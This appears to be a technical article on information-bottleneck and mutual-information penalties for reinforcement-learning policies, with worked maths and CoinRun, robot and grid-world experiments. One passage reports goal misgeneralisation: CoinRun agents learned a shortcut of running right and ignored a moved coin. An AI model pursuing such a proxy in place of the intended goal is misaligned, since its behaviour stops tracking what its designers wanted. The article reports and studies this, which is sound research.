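# Information-bottleneck penalties on reinforcement-learning policies

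## Overfitting in reinforcement learning and the information bottleneck

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward signal scores the outcome, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent overfits when it performs very well in its training environments but much worse in new ones of the same kind. A common explanation is that the agent has learned to react to details that happened to coincide with reward during training but are irrelevant elsewhere.

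Regularisation means adding something to training to discourage overfitting. Information-bottleneck methods add a penalty proportional to how much information about its surroundings the agent uses when it chooses what to do. People who recommend the penalty tend to treat three claims as one: that it makes behaviour simpler, that it narrows the gap between training and test scores, and that it helps in environments unlike the training ones. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a simple policy can fail on new levels, and a policy that handles new levels can still fail once something about the levels changes.

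### A game agent and 500 levels

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a platform game called CoinRun to measure overfitting. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and the only reward is a fixed one for reaching the coin. A program generates each level from a numerical seed, so researchers can create as many levels as they need.

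The state, s, is the situation at one moment of play. The CoinRun agent receives only an observation of the state, a 64×64-pixel colour image, but the distinction matters little for this game. An action, a, is a move such as running right or jumping. The policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and in practice it is a neural network. The return is the total reward over one attempt at a level, usually with later rewards weighted slightly less. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return.

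The average is over levels as well as chance events within a level. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a collection of environments as a contextual Markov decision process. Each episode starts with a context drawn at random from some distribution. The context stays fixed throughout the episode and determines everything about the environment except which actions are available. In CoinRun, the context is the level's seed. A researcher who trains on 500 levels uses a fixed set of 500 seeds, then tests on seeds drawn from the whole range.

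Cobbe and colleagues did this with training sets of different sizes, using a network with three convolutional layers and a deeper one. The scores are percentages of levels solved.

| Training levels | Three-layer network, training levels | Three-layer network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
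| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |

The generalisation gap is performance on the training environments minus performance on unseen ones. With 500 training levels, it is about 19 points for the deeper network and 27 for the three-layer one. However, as Kirk and colleagues point out, a policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of zero, and a method can shrink the gap just by making the agent worse at its training levels. An information penalty could easily do that, so the test score needs to be reported alongside the gap.

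For years few researchers noticed this overfitting, because the popular benchmarks tested agents on the same games they had trained on. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) showed how misleading such tests can be. The researchers trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels in each of 16 procedurally generated games, including CoinRun, roughly the way standard Atari training works. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

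### Old levels, new levels and changed levels

Researchers can test a trained agent on three kinds of levels. Replaying the training levels measures how well training went, and playing new levels from the same generator measures overfitting in the ordinary statistical sense. The third kind comes from a different distribution, for example with changed physics or layout. Only this last test is out-of-distribution (OOD), although writers sometimes use the term for any level the agent hasn't seen.

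In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested CoinRun agents out of distribution by moving the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, during training, but was at a random reachable spot during testing. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had both earned full reward in training, and the agents had learned to go right. A habit like this, which earns reward in training without tracking the task elsewhere, is a shortcut.

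Training on more levels of the same sort doesn't fix this. A later paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), reports an agent trained on 100,000 levels, far more than the deeper network in the table needed to close its gap. When the coin was moved, the agent collected it in 59.13% of levels. A script that cycled between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down collected it in 55.50%, just by bumping into it. The agent's small advantage may come entirely from being better at staying alive.

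Benchmarks also differ in whether the agent may learn during the test. In zero-shot testing, the researcher freezes the network and records its score. All the CoinRun results above are zero-shot. An earlier benchmark based on the game Sonic the Hedgehog allowed a million time steps of further training on the test levels. That measures how fast an agent learns a new task. A compressed representation might well be a good starting point for learning even where the frozen policy fails, so a gain after retraining is not evidence of a zero-shot gain.

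### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Penalizing a policy for information requires measuring that information. This takes three quantities, which can be calculated in an example with just two actions, run and jump.

Entropy measures uncertainty:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Natural logarithms give nats, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. A policy that jumps half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. One that jumps one time in ten is more predictable, so its entropy is lower, at 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits.

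The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution, p, is from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a)/q(a)]

Suppose the policy jumps with probability 0.9 in front of an obstacle and otherwise runs, while q assigns probability 0.5 to each action. The policy's divergence from q is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), which is 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It also depends on their order, and swapping them gives 0.737 bits.

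Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Between states and actions it is the average KL divergence from the policy's behaviour in each state to its behaviour averaged over all states:

I(S;A) = average over s of KL(π(a|s)‖p(a))

Suppose a policy jumps with probability 0.9 in the half of states that show an obstacle and 0.1 in the half that show clear ground. Overall it jumps half the time. The KL divergence of each state's action distribution from that average is 0.531 bits, so I(S;A) is 0.531 bits. Subtracting entropies gives the same answer, since uncertainty about the action is 1 bit before the state is known and 0.469 bits after.

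I(S;A) measures a policy's complexity by how much its actions depend on the state. A policy that ignores the state scores zero, however large its network. A policy that jumps at every obstacle and nowhere else scores one bit if obstacles fill half the states, but only 0.469 bits if they fill one state in ten. I(S;A) is an average that weights each state by how often it comes up, so reacting sharply to a rare state adds little to it.

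### What the bottleneck keeps

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted a precise account of what makes a summary good. Their example was speech. A transcript contains far less information than the sound wave, by orders of magnitude, and loses nothing about the words. For someone who wants to identify the speaker, though, the transcript is a poor summary. Which details are relevant depends on what one wants to predict, so they brought in a second variable, Y, to define relevance. The task is then to compress a signal X into a code Z while keeping as much as possible of what Z reveals about Y:

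maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X)

β is an exchange rate. At β = 0.1, another bit about X is worth keeping only if it brings more than a tenth of a bit about Y. At β = 0 detail costs nothing and Z may as well copy X. At β = 1 or above nothing is worth keeping, since Z gets all its information about Y through X and can't hold more about Y than it holds about X. The 1999 paper has β multiplying I(Z;Y) instead, so there a large β means little compression. Both conventions survive in the literature. In the formula above, larger β means more compression.

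Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best code. Translated into the convention above, it is

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−KL(p(y|x)‖p(y|z)) / β)

The formula tends to assign an input x to the code z whose implied prediction of Y is closest to x's own. Two CoinRun images with different scenery that call for the same move would therefore share a code. As β rises, a mismatch between predictions lowers the probability of assignment less, and the codes get coarser. Because p(z) and p(y|z) depend on the assignment that the formula defines, an algorithm has to alternate between updating the assignment and updating these two distributions until they converge.

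That works for small discrete problems. For images, *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced the mutual information terms with bounds that a neural network can optimise. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the resulting classifier got 1.13% of the 10,000 test images wrong, against 1.38% for a network without the penalty, a difference of only 25 images. When β rose above about 0.01, the error rate increased sharply because the code held fewer than log₂(10), or about 3.3, bits, which is too few to distinguish ten digits. At very small β, the network overfitted.

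Two words recur in arguments for the method. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define them exactly. A code Z is sufficient if it loses nothing about Y, that is, I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). It is minimal if, among all sufficient codes, it holds the least information about X. They define a nuisance, N, as anything that affects X but is independent of Y, and prove that for a sufficient code

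I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y)

Suppose Y is whether to jump now, which carries 1 bit of information, and a sufficient code holds 5 bits about the picture. At most 4 of those bits can concern a nuisance such as the artwork. If the code is compressed to 1 bit and remains sufficient, it can't hold any information about the artwork. Most distributions don't have an exact minimal sufficient code, according to *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning. The bottleneck relaxes this requirement by letting the code be noisy and lose some of what X reveals about Y.

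This is the best theoretical reason to expect a bottleneck to reduce overfitting, but it has two limitations. First, the inequality is about the true distribution of X and Y, while training uses a sample. Over 500 levels, some artwork will correlate with some moves by chance, so within the sample the artwork isn't quite a nuisance, and the penalty removes it only if encoding it raises the reward by less than it raises the penalty. Second, the argument doesn't help when the coin is moved. As long as the coin is at the end of the level during training, a code that tracks one doesn't need to track the other, and minimality gives no reason to keep the coin.

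### From a classifier to a policy

A policy has no labels to serve as Y, so the return usually takes their place. The training algorithm maximises average return minus β times the information used, so β sets how much reward is subtracted per bit. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) stay closer to the original information bottleneck by treating the agent's own actions as labels. They weight each action by its advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the agent's average behaviour in that state.

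An agent's actions determine what it sees next, whereas a classifier gets the next picture even if it mislabels the current one. A bottleneck works by adding noise, which can cause a badly timed jump that ends the attempt before the agent collects data from the rest of the level. The training targets are also noisy, because the agent judges its actions partly by its own estimates of future reward, which are poor early in training. Early data also cover few states, nearly all of them close to the start of a level, so they can contain many accidental correlations.

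Igl and colleagues argue for the bottleneck because data are scarce early in training, and worst-case bounds from supervised learning favour stronger compression when examples are few. They concede that compression "does not guarantee robustness" when the distribution shifts, but think it reasonable to expect robustness in most environments, for example because the underlying mechanism, such as the laws of physics, stays the same. That seems too hopeful as a general rule. When Langosco's group moved the coin, their agent often ignored it, even though the game's physics had not changed.

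### KL terms that look alike

Papers in this area often use KL penalties that look similar when written out. Readers can tell them apart by checking which two distributions each penalty compares.

- A KL term from π(a|s) to a state-independent prior, q(a), charges the policy for letting its actions depend on the state, and is an upper bound on I(S;A).
- A KL term from the encoder's output, p(z|s), to a fixed code distribution, r(z), often a standard normal distribution, charges for the information that an internal representation holds about the state, whatever the policy then does with it.
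- A KL term from π(a|s) to a reference model, π_ref(a|s), in language-model training usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, charges for departing from that model's behaviour; the reference model reads the same input, so a policy that copies it pays nothing however much detail both of them use.
- A KL term between the new policy and the previous policy limits how far one training update can move, and puts no price on complexity.

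The last of these is known as a trust region. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, an algorithm that caps the average divergence at a small constant δ for each update. Because each update is compared with the policy just before it, many small updates can add up to a policy of any complexity. PPO, the simpler and widely used successor, replaces the cap with a penalty or with clipping, which ignores any gain from pushing an action's probability too far from its old value. Cobbe and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents with PPO, and the agents still overfitted.

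## Penalising how much actions depend on the state

The simplest place to put an information penalty is on the actions themselves. The training algorithm then looks for the policy that maximises

E[return] − β I(S;A)

where E[return] is the average return and I(S;A) is the mutual information between states and actions. A policy that tailors its actions to the state has to earn enough extra reward to make up for the penalty. The mathematics is simplest with natural logarithms, which make β a price per nat. A price of 0.5 per nat comes to about 0.35 per bit.

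### An upper bound from any prior

Calculating I(S;A) requires p(a), the policy's action distribution averaged over all the states it visits, and this average shifts with every training update. Algorithms therefore compare the policy with a stand-in, a prior q(a) that doesn't depend on the state. Splitting the logarithm inside the KL divergence shows what the substitution does:

ln[π(a|s)/q(a)] = ln[π(a|s)/p(a)] + ln[p(a)/q(a)]

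Averaging both sides over states and actions gives

average over s of KL(π(a|s)‖q(a)) = I(S;A) + KL(p(a)‖q(a))

A KL divergence is never negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound on I(S;A) for any prior q(a). They are equal when q(a) = p(a).

The earlier example policy, which jumps at most obstacles and half the time overall, has an I(S;A) of 0.531 bits. Its average KL divergence from a prior that jumps a quarter of the time is 0.739 bits. The extra 0.208 bits are the KL divergence of the policy's average action distribution from that prior.

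An algorithm can therefore train the prior alongside the policy, moving q(a) towards the distribution of the policy's recent actions. A prior that lags behind the policy makes the penalty too high, never too low. *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) derives a similar bound for priors that depend on part of the state.

### The best policy for a single decision

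Suppose a state comes up with probability p(s), the agent takes one action, receives the reward r(s,a), and the episode ends. If the prior is fixed, each state is a separate problem, which is to choose the probabilities π(a|s) that maximise

Σ π(a|s) [r(s,a) − β ln(π(a|s)/q(a))]

subject to their adding up to 1. A Lagrange multiplier, λ, enforces that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero gives

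r(s,a) − β ln(π(a|s)/q(a)) − β − λ = 0

The last two terms are the same for every action, so they only affect the normalisation. Solving for the policy, and using the fact that the best prior for any policy is its own average p(a), gives

π(a|s) ∝ p(a) exp(r(s,a)/β)

The best policy starts from how often the agent takes each action across all states, then shifts probability towards the actions that earn more reward in the current state. A larger β makes the shift smaller.

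Since p(a) is an average of π(a|s), the formula doesn't give the answer directly, so an algorithm has to find it iteratively. The algorithm starts with a policy that gives every action some probability, averages it over states to get p(a), uses the formula to get a new policy, and repeats. This is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm from rate-distortion theory, the theory of lossy compression. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, prove that it converges. If the first policy is uniform over |A| actions, their bound on the average shortfall over M rounds is β ln|A| / M, so a stronger penalty may need more rounds.

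Stopping the optimisation algorithm too early can give misleading results. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023) simulated an agent choosing among three options that it believed to be worth about −1, 0 and 1. They penalised the information passing from the agent's beliefs to its choice. As the penalty increased, the agent stopped choosing first the worst option and then the middle one. At very large penalties, its choices drifted towards uniform. That can't be optimal, because always choosing the best option also uses no information and has a higher expected reward. Their algorithm starts from uniform choices and runs for a fixed number of iterations, so it had probably not converged.

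For an example that needs no computer, let there be two equally likely states, each with its own right action. The right action earns 1 and the wrong one 0. By symmetry p(a) is one half for both actions, so the probability of the right action is

e^(1/β) / (e^(1/β) + 1)

At β = 0.5 this is 0.88, and the policy uses 0.47 bits. It makes mistakes even though the state determines the correct action, because going from 88% to 100% would raise the penalty by 0.18 and the reward by only 0.12.

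### A rare state gets ignored

If one of the two states instead comes up 90% of the time and the other 10%, the best policy at β = 0.5 takes the common state's action every time. This policy uses no information about the state and is always wrong in the rare one.

The alternating updates show where this starts. Suppose the rare state's action currently has a small overall probability, ε. The next update multiplies its probability by about e^(1/β) in the rare state, where it is right, and by about e^(−1/β) in the common state. Its new overall probability is therefore about

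ε × (0.1 e^(1/β) + 0.9 e^(−1/β))

The bracket is greater than 1 only if e^(1/β) > 9, which means β < 1/ln 9 ≈ 0.455. At β = 0.5 the bracket is 0.86, so the action's probability shrinks by about 14% each round, towards zero. The objective is concave in the prior, so no other prior gives a better solution.

Below the threshold the policy does respond to the rare state, but less and less reliably as β rises.

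| β | Right in the common state | Right in the rare state | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.47 bits |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 94% | 0.41 bits |
| 0.3 | 99.7% | 68% | 0.25 bits |
| 0.4 | 99.8% | 26% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0 bits |

The average reward only falls from 1 to 0.9 over the whole table, so someone watching the average could easily miss that the policy stops responding to the rare state. The β at which it stops depends on the rewards in that state as well as how often the state occurs. If the right action there earned 2 instead of 1, the policy would keep responding until β reached about 1.07.

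This helps generalisation if the rare state is a coincidence in one training level, but is harmful if the state is a real though uncommon hazard. The penalty does not distinguish between the two cases, but a large enough reward for handling the hazard can outweigh it.

### A uniform prior gives entropy regularisation

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms already give the agent a bonus for acting randomly, mainly to keep it exploring. This entropy regularisation is the same KL penalty with the prior fixed at the uniform distribution, because then

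KL(π(a|s)‖q(a)) = ln|A| − H(π(a|s))

where H is the entropy of the agent's choice in state s. The first term is a constant, so subtracting β times the divergence amounts to adding β times the entropy.

Unlike a penalty on I(S;A), a penalty on divergence from a uniform prior also penalises the policy for preferring some actions overall. For example, if there are two actions, a CoinRun policy that always runs has an I(S;A) of zero, the lowest possible value, but its divergence from the uniform prior is 1 bit, the highest possible.

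Under a strong penalty, the two versions lead to quite different behaviour. In a small grid world, Leibfried and Grau-Moya found that the value of each state fell to what an agent would get by acting at random when the prior was uniform, but only to the value of the best policy that ignores the state when the prior was learned. An experiment with an entropy bonus is therefore weak evidence about penalties on I(S;A), even though the formulas differ only in the prior.

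### From one decision to many

When an episode has many steps, the optimal policy has the same form, but the immediate reward gives way to

r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, γ is slightly below 1 and discounts later rewards, and V is the value of a state, counting future rewards minus future information penalties. An action can now be worth taking because it reduces the information the agent needs later. For example, an agent might prefer a long corridor, where the same action works at every step, to a shorter route with many turns. Van Dijk and Polani (2011) studied this effect in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*.

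The mathematics also becomes harder, for two reasons. The policy now affects which states come up, so p(s) changes whenever the policy does. Also, value iteration, the standard way to compute V, ordinarily improves each state's value separately. That isn't possible here because p(a) depends on what the policy does in every state. Leibfried and Grau-Moya deal with the first difficulty in their theory by fixing p(s) in advance. They then prove that the alternating updates find the best policy and prior for one round of value iteration. They don't prove that the full sequence of rounds converges, but it did in their grid-world experiments.

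Tishby and Polani (2011), in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, had already combined the alternating updates with value iteration. They defined a quantity called information-to-go, the information needed to specify all future states and actions relative to a prior. Each step adds two terms:

ln[p(s′|s,a)/p̂(s′)] + ln[π(a′|s′)/p̂(a′)]

where a′ is the next action and p̂ marks the priors. The second term is the familiar cost of a state-dependent action. The first measures how strongly the environment responds to what the agent did, so their penalty covers more than I(S;A).

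One experiment tested the method in a maze where the agent loses one point per step until it reaches the far corner. Under a strong penalty, the agent wandered almost at random and took a long time to arrive. Weaker penalties led to shorter routes. As the penalty approached zero, the method still produced the policy that needed the least information among those with the best return. This suggests that when a task has several equally good solutions, the policy can be simplified to some extent without reducing its return.

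*Trading Value and Information in MDPs* (Rubin, Shamir and Tishby, 2012) connects the penalty to overfitting using PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how far results on a sample can stray from the true average. The limit is tighter the closer the learned policy stays to a prior chosen in advance. *An information-theoretic account of semantic interference in word production* (Futrell, 2020) summarises the paper as showing that penalised policies are generally simpler and less prone to overfitting to their environment. Tishby and Polani describe an earlier version of the result more narrowly, as a limit on how much the return varies between runs, which doesn't ensure that a policy learned in one maze will be useful in another.

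### Learned priors in deep reinforcement learning

Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx (2019), in *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization*, extended the learned prior to neural networks. They started from soft Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action under an entropy bonus that encourages the agent to put some probability on every action. They argued that this bonus is undesirable when some actions matter much more than others, and replaced the algorithm's uniform prior with a learned one. Leibfried and Grau-Moya report that the change significantly improved on ordinary soft Q-learning in Atari games.

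In *Deep RL with Information Constrained Policies* (Malloy, Sims and colleagues, 2020), the agent usually takes its most probable action and otherwise draws one from a learned prior. The prior helps the agent explore by favouring actions that have generally been useful. The penalty weakens during training, and by the end it no longer limits how much the policy depends on the state, since the method was not meant to produce a simple final policy.

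Leibfried and Grau-Moya extended the idea to continuous actions, such as the forces at a robot's joints, with an actor-critic algorithm called MIRACLE. One network chooses actions and others estimate their value. Another network learns the prior, q(a), by learning to turn random noise into actions that resemble those in the replay buffer, a store of the agent's past experience. Averaging over many noise samples gives an estimate of q(a). Some of the stored actions come from older versions of the policy, so the prior lags somewhat behind the current policy.

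Leibfried and Grau-Moya compared MIRACLE with soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm with an entropy bonus, in a robot simulator. The two implementations were identical except for the prior, and each experiment used ten random seeds. MIRACLE did consistently better on the simpler robots and clearly better on a four-legged one called Ant, but it didn't do better on every robot. They note that a learned prior favours actions close to past ones, which may not be the best. Every robot was tested on the task it had trained on, so the experiments measured learning performance but not generalisation.

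### Robots with altered physics

Malloy and colleagues tested how well their algorithm, CLAC, generalises. CLAC is SAC with a penalty on I(S;A) in place of the entropy bonus. Its prior is a normal distribution whose mean and variance follow the agent's recent actions. They compared CLAC with SAC and with their own imitation of Grau-Moya's method, which was CLAC with a declining β and occasional random actions.

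The researchers trained 8 agents on Ant for a million steps and 20 on a double pendulum for 50,000. They kept the physical parameters fixed during training, then drew new ones 50 or 100 times. The ranges for Ant were as follows:

| Parameter | Smaller changes | Larger changes |
|---|---|---|
| Joint friction | 0.475–0.525 | 0.45–0.475 or 0.525–0.55 |
| Torso mass | 0.95–1.05 | 0.90–0.95 or 1.05–1.10 |
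| Force | 0.42–0.58 | 0.38–0.42 or 0.58–0.62 |
| Gravity | 9.31–10.29 | 8.82–9.31 or 10.29–10.76 |

CLAC kept its high performance under both sets of changes, while the other two methods lost much of theirs. The advantage was clearer on Ant than on the pendulum. The researchers had chosen the strength of each penalty based on performance on the unchanged robots (0.2 for Ant and 2.0 for the pendulum), so they hadn't tuned CLAC to the changes.

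This is evidence of a benefit out of distribution, although most of the changes were 10% or less and eight agents is a small sample. The experiment compares a lasting penalty on I(S;A) with an entropy bonus and with a fading penalty. Because all three methods used a penalty or bonus, it doesn't show how an agent with no regularisation would have done.

Malloy and colleagues also ran an experiment on an artificial task, a chain of five states, which they say they designed to bring out differences between the methods. The agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and its chance of moving forward depends on how far that number is from a hidden value attached to the current state. Every 50,000 steps, the researchers redrew the hidden values from the same distribution, and the agents went on training. With 48 agents per method, CLAC did worse than the others immediately after a change but recovered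 quickly and overtook them. Malloy and colleagues suggest that CLAC learned faster after a change because it had acquired a useful prior over where hidden values tend to lie.

They explain the results on robots by saying that the penalty discourages an agent from acting differently in similar states for a tiny gain in reward. But I(S;A) doesn't measure how similar states are. Suppose one CoinRun policy jumps at obstacles, and another has memorised whether to jump in each training image. If they take the same actions in training, they have the same I(S;A). With two actions, it can't exceed 1 bit, however much the second policy has memorised. The penalty discourages memorising only where it makes the actions more varied. Any tendency to treat similar states alike has to come from the network, which usually produces similar outputs for similar inputs.

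### Switching between twenty maps

The most systematic test of what happens when the environment changes comes from cognitive science, where researchers use I(S;A) to describe the limits on human decision-making and call the approach policy compression. The theory is that people limit how much the situation influences their actions because they have only so much attention and memory. Futrell gives several reasons for measuring the effort this way. One is Hick's law, the finding that the time people take to choose grows with the logarithm of the number of options. I(S;A) fits this pattern because it equals log|A| when someone starts with no preference among |A| options and always picks the one the situation calls for.

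Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, built a learning algorithm on this idea, MI-SARSA. Ordinary SARSA keeps a table of values, Q(s,a), one for each action in each state, and adjusts an entry every time the agent acts. MI-SARSA does three things at each step. First it updates the prior, moving it a small distance λ towards the action just taken:

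p(a) ← (1 − λ) p(a) + λ if a was the action taken, and (1 − λ) p(a) otherwise

Then it subtracts the information cost from the reward:

r̂ = r − β [ln π(a|s) − ln p(a)]

Finally it makes the usual SARSA update with the adjusted reward, where α is the learning rate and a′ is the action the agent takes next:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r̂ + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Suppose the agent takes an action with probability 0.9 in the current state but only 0.3 overall. The log ratio of these probabilities is ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, so at β = 0.5 the reward falls by 0.55. If the action is less likely in the current state than overall, the reward rises.

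The agent chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), where τ is a fixed temperature. This isn't quite the optimal form derived earlier. In a one-step problem, the updates settle at

π(a|s) ∝ p(a)^(β/(β+τ)) exp(r(s,a)/(β+τ))

Even the agent with β = 0 therefore acts somewhat randomly. Raising β both pulls the policy towards the prior and makes it less sensitive to reward.

Wu and Sims used two standard grid tasks. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses an 8×8 grid, gaining 10 points at the goal, losing 10 in a hole and losing 1 for each step. In Cliff Walking, it crosses a 4×12 grid along the edge of a cliff and loses 100 points if it falls. With a single map, stronger penalties gave simpler policies and lower returns. The policies stayed specific near holes and along the cliff edge, where a mistake loses many points, and became more uniform elsewhere. Wu and Sims treat the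 information cost in each state as a prediction of reaction time, and so predict slower decisions in the dangerous places. They haven't compared these predictions with human data.

In the main test, each agent spent 100 episodes on each of 20 maps in succession. One was the standard map. The other 19 had different holes in Frozen Lake, or three randomly placed monsters in Cliff Walking. Wu and Sims tried 51 values of β between 0 and 5, with 50 random seeds for each value. They measured the change at each switch as the average return over the first 20 episodes on the new map minus the average over the last 20 on the old one. They also recorded the final return on each map, averaged over the last 20 episodes.

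With weak penalties, returns dropped sharply at each switch. As β rose, the drop shrank towards zero, but the final return fell steadily in both tasks. The best β therefore depends on how often the environment changes and how harmful a bad start is.

At the highest values of β the change was sometimes positive, so agents did better at the start of a new map than at the end of the old one. Wu and Sims caution against reading this as successful transfer. It can instead be a sign of underfitting. A strong penalty slows learning, so an agent may still be improving when its 100 episodes run out. If it keeps improving after the switch, its early score on the new map can be higher than its late score on the old one, even though it has mastered neither.

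A small drop in performance can mislead in the same way as a small generalisation gap, because an agent that does badly on both maps also shows little drop.

Even the first 20 episodes on a new map include learning, so this is not a zero-shot test. A zero-shot test would hardly have been possible, because the agent's state is only its position on the grid. It can't see holes or monsters, so no policy could avoid them in new places before running into them. The experiment measures how much habits tied to particular squares hinder the agent when the squares change. An agent that can see what is ahead has a different problem, because it must work out which parts of the picture to use.

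## Penalising the information in an internal representation

At every step, a CoinRun agent receives 12,288 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and uses them to choose one of a handful of actions. A penalty on I(S;A) applies only to the network's output, the action. The penalty can instead apply to an internal representation. An encoder turns the state into a code, Z, and the remaining layers choose the action from Z alone, so anything missing from Z can't affect the agent's behaviour.

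The usual way to penalise the information in an internal representation is the variational information bottleneck (VIB), which Alemi and colleagues introduced for classifying images. It limits this information by adding noise to the representation and penalising precision.

### A noisy code

For each dimension of the code, the encoder outputs a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ. The network draws a random value, z, from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and passes z on to the policy. The training algorithm then subtracts β times the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution, p(z|s), to a fixed distribution, r(z). This is normally the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If each dimension has its own independent noise, the divergence is a sum over dimensions:

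KL(p(z|s)‖r(z)) = Σ ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A single dimension with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 costs ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or 0.82 nats. Other settings cost more or less:

| Mean | Standard deviation | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.31 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.50 |

An encoder that outputs mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every state incurs no penalty, but the policy then receives pure noise. For the code to be useful, the means must differ between states by amounts that are large compared with the noise. The encoder can achieve this by spreading the means or by reducing the noise. The penalty grows with the square of the mean, so spreading the means soon makes it large. Reducing the noise increases the penalty more slowly. Once the standard deviation is small, halving it adds about 0.69 nats, which is one bit.

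Suppose half the states in a game show an obstacle, and the encoder sets the mean to 1 for those and −1 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The cost is 0.82 nats in every state, or 1.18 bits. That is more than the single bit it takes to say whether there is an obstacle, so the penalty must be charging for something else as well. *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) gives the general formula, which has the same form as the one for penalties on actions:

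average over s of KL(p(z|s)‖r(z)) = I(S;Z) + KL(p(z)‖r(z))

Here p(z) is the distribution of codes averaged over all states. In the example it has two humps, near 1 and −1, while r(z) has only one. The code carries 0.91 bits about the state, and the mismatch between p(z) and r(z) accounts for the other 0.27 bits.

The penalty also limits how much the actions depend on the state. This follows from the data processing inequality, which says that no further processing of Z can recover information that Z has lost. Therefore

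I(S;A) ≤ I(S;Z) ≤ average over s of KL(p(z|s)‖r(z))

If the policy in the example jumps whenever z is positive, it chooses correctly 97.7% of the time, and I(S;A) is 0.84 bits. The three quantities are then 0.84, 0.91 and 1.18 bits.

The first inequality holds only if the policy gets information about the state solely through the code Z. Igl and colleagues note that two earlier combinations of reinforcement learning with the VIB gave the policy the raw state as well as Z. In such a design, a penalty on Z doesn't limit I(S;A).

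The bound also doesn't limit what happens inside the encoder, so moving the penalty to the code doesn't fully prevent memorising. The encoder could memorise whether to jump in each training image and output 1 or −1, and I(S;Z) would be the same as for an encoder that detects obstacles. The penalty does discourage a detailed code that later layers could use for memorising. For example, a code needs about 9 bits to identify one of 500 equally common training levels.

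### Training through random draws

Neural networks learn by gradients, so the training algorithm has to know how a small change in μ or σ would affect the result. A random draw gets in the way of that calculation. The reparameterisation trick is to draw a number ε from the standard normal distribution and then compute

z = μ + σε

If μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = −0.6, then z = 0.7. The distribution of z is the same as before, but the randomness now comes from ε, which is an outside input. Raising μ by a small amount raises z by the same amount, and raising σ by a small amount lowers z by 0.6 times that amount. A single draw of ε per state gives an estimate of the gradient that is correct on average.

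The encoder must also keep σ positive. Alemi and colleagues passed the encoder's output through a function that is always positive, while in *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) the network learns the logarithm of the variance.

At a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty pulls the mean towards 0 with strength β and pushes the standard deviation up towards 1 with strength 1.5β. The reward counteracts this only if the lost detail would make the agent perform worse. When β is very small, the standard deviation shrinks towards zero and the network becomes almost deterministic. When β is too large, the code collapses, meaning every state gets nearly the same distribution.

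Alemi and colleagues saw this collapse in a two-dimensional code for handwritten digits. As β rose, the noise around each image grew relative to the distances between images, and the classes began to overlap. Past a critical value, the code lost essentially all information about the digit. Collapse is a particular danger in reinforcement learning, because an agent that rarely earns reward gets little signal to counteract the penalty. *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore raises β gradually during training.

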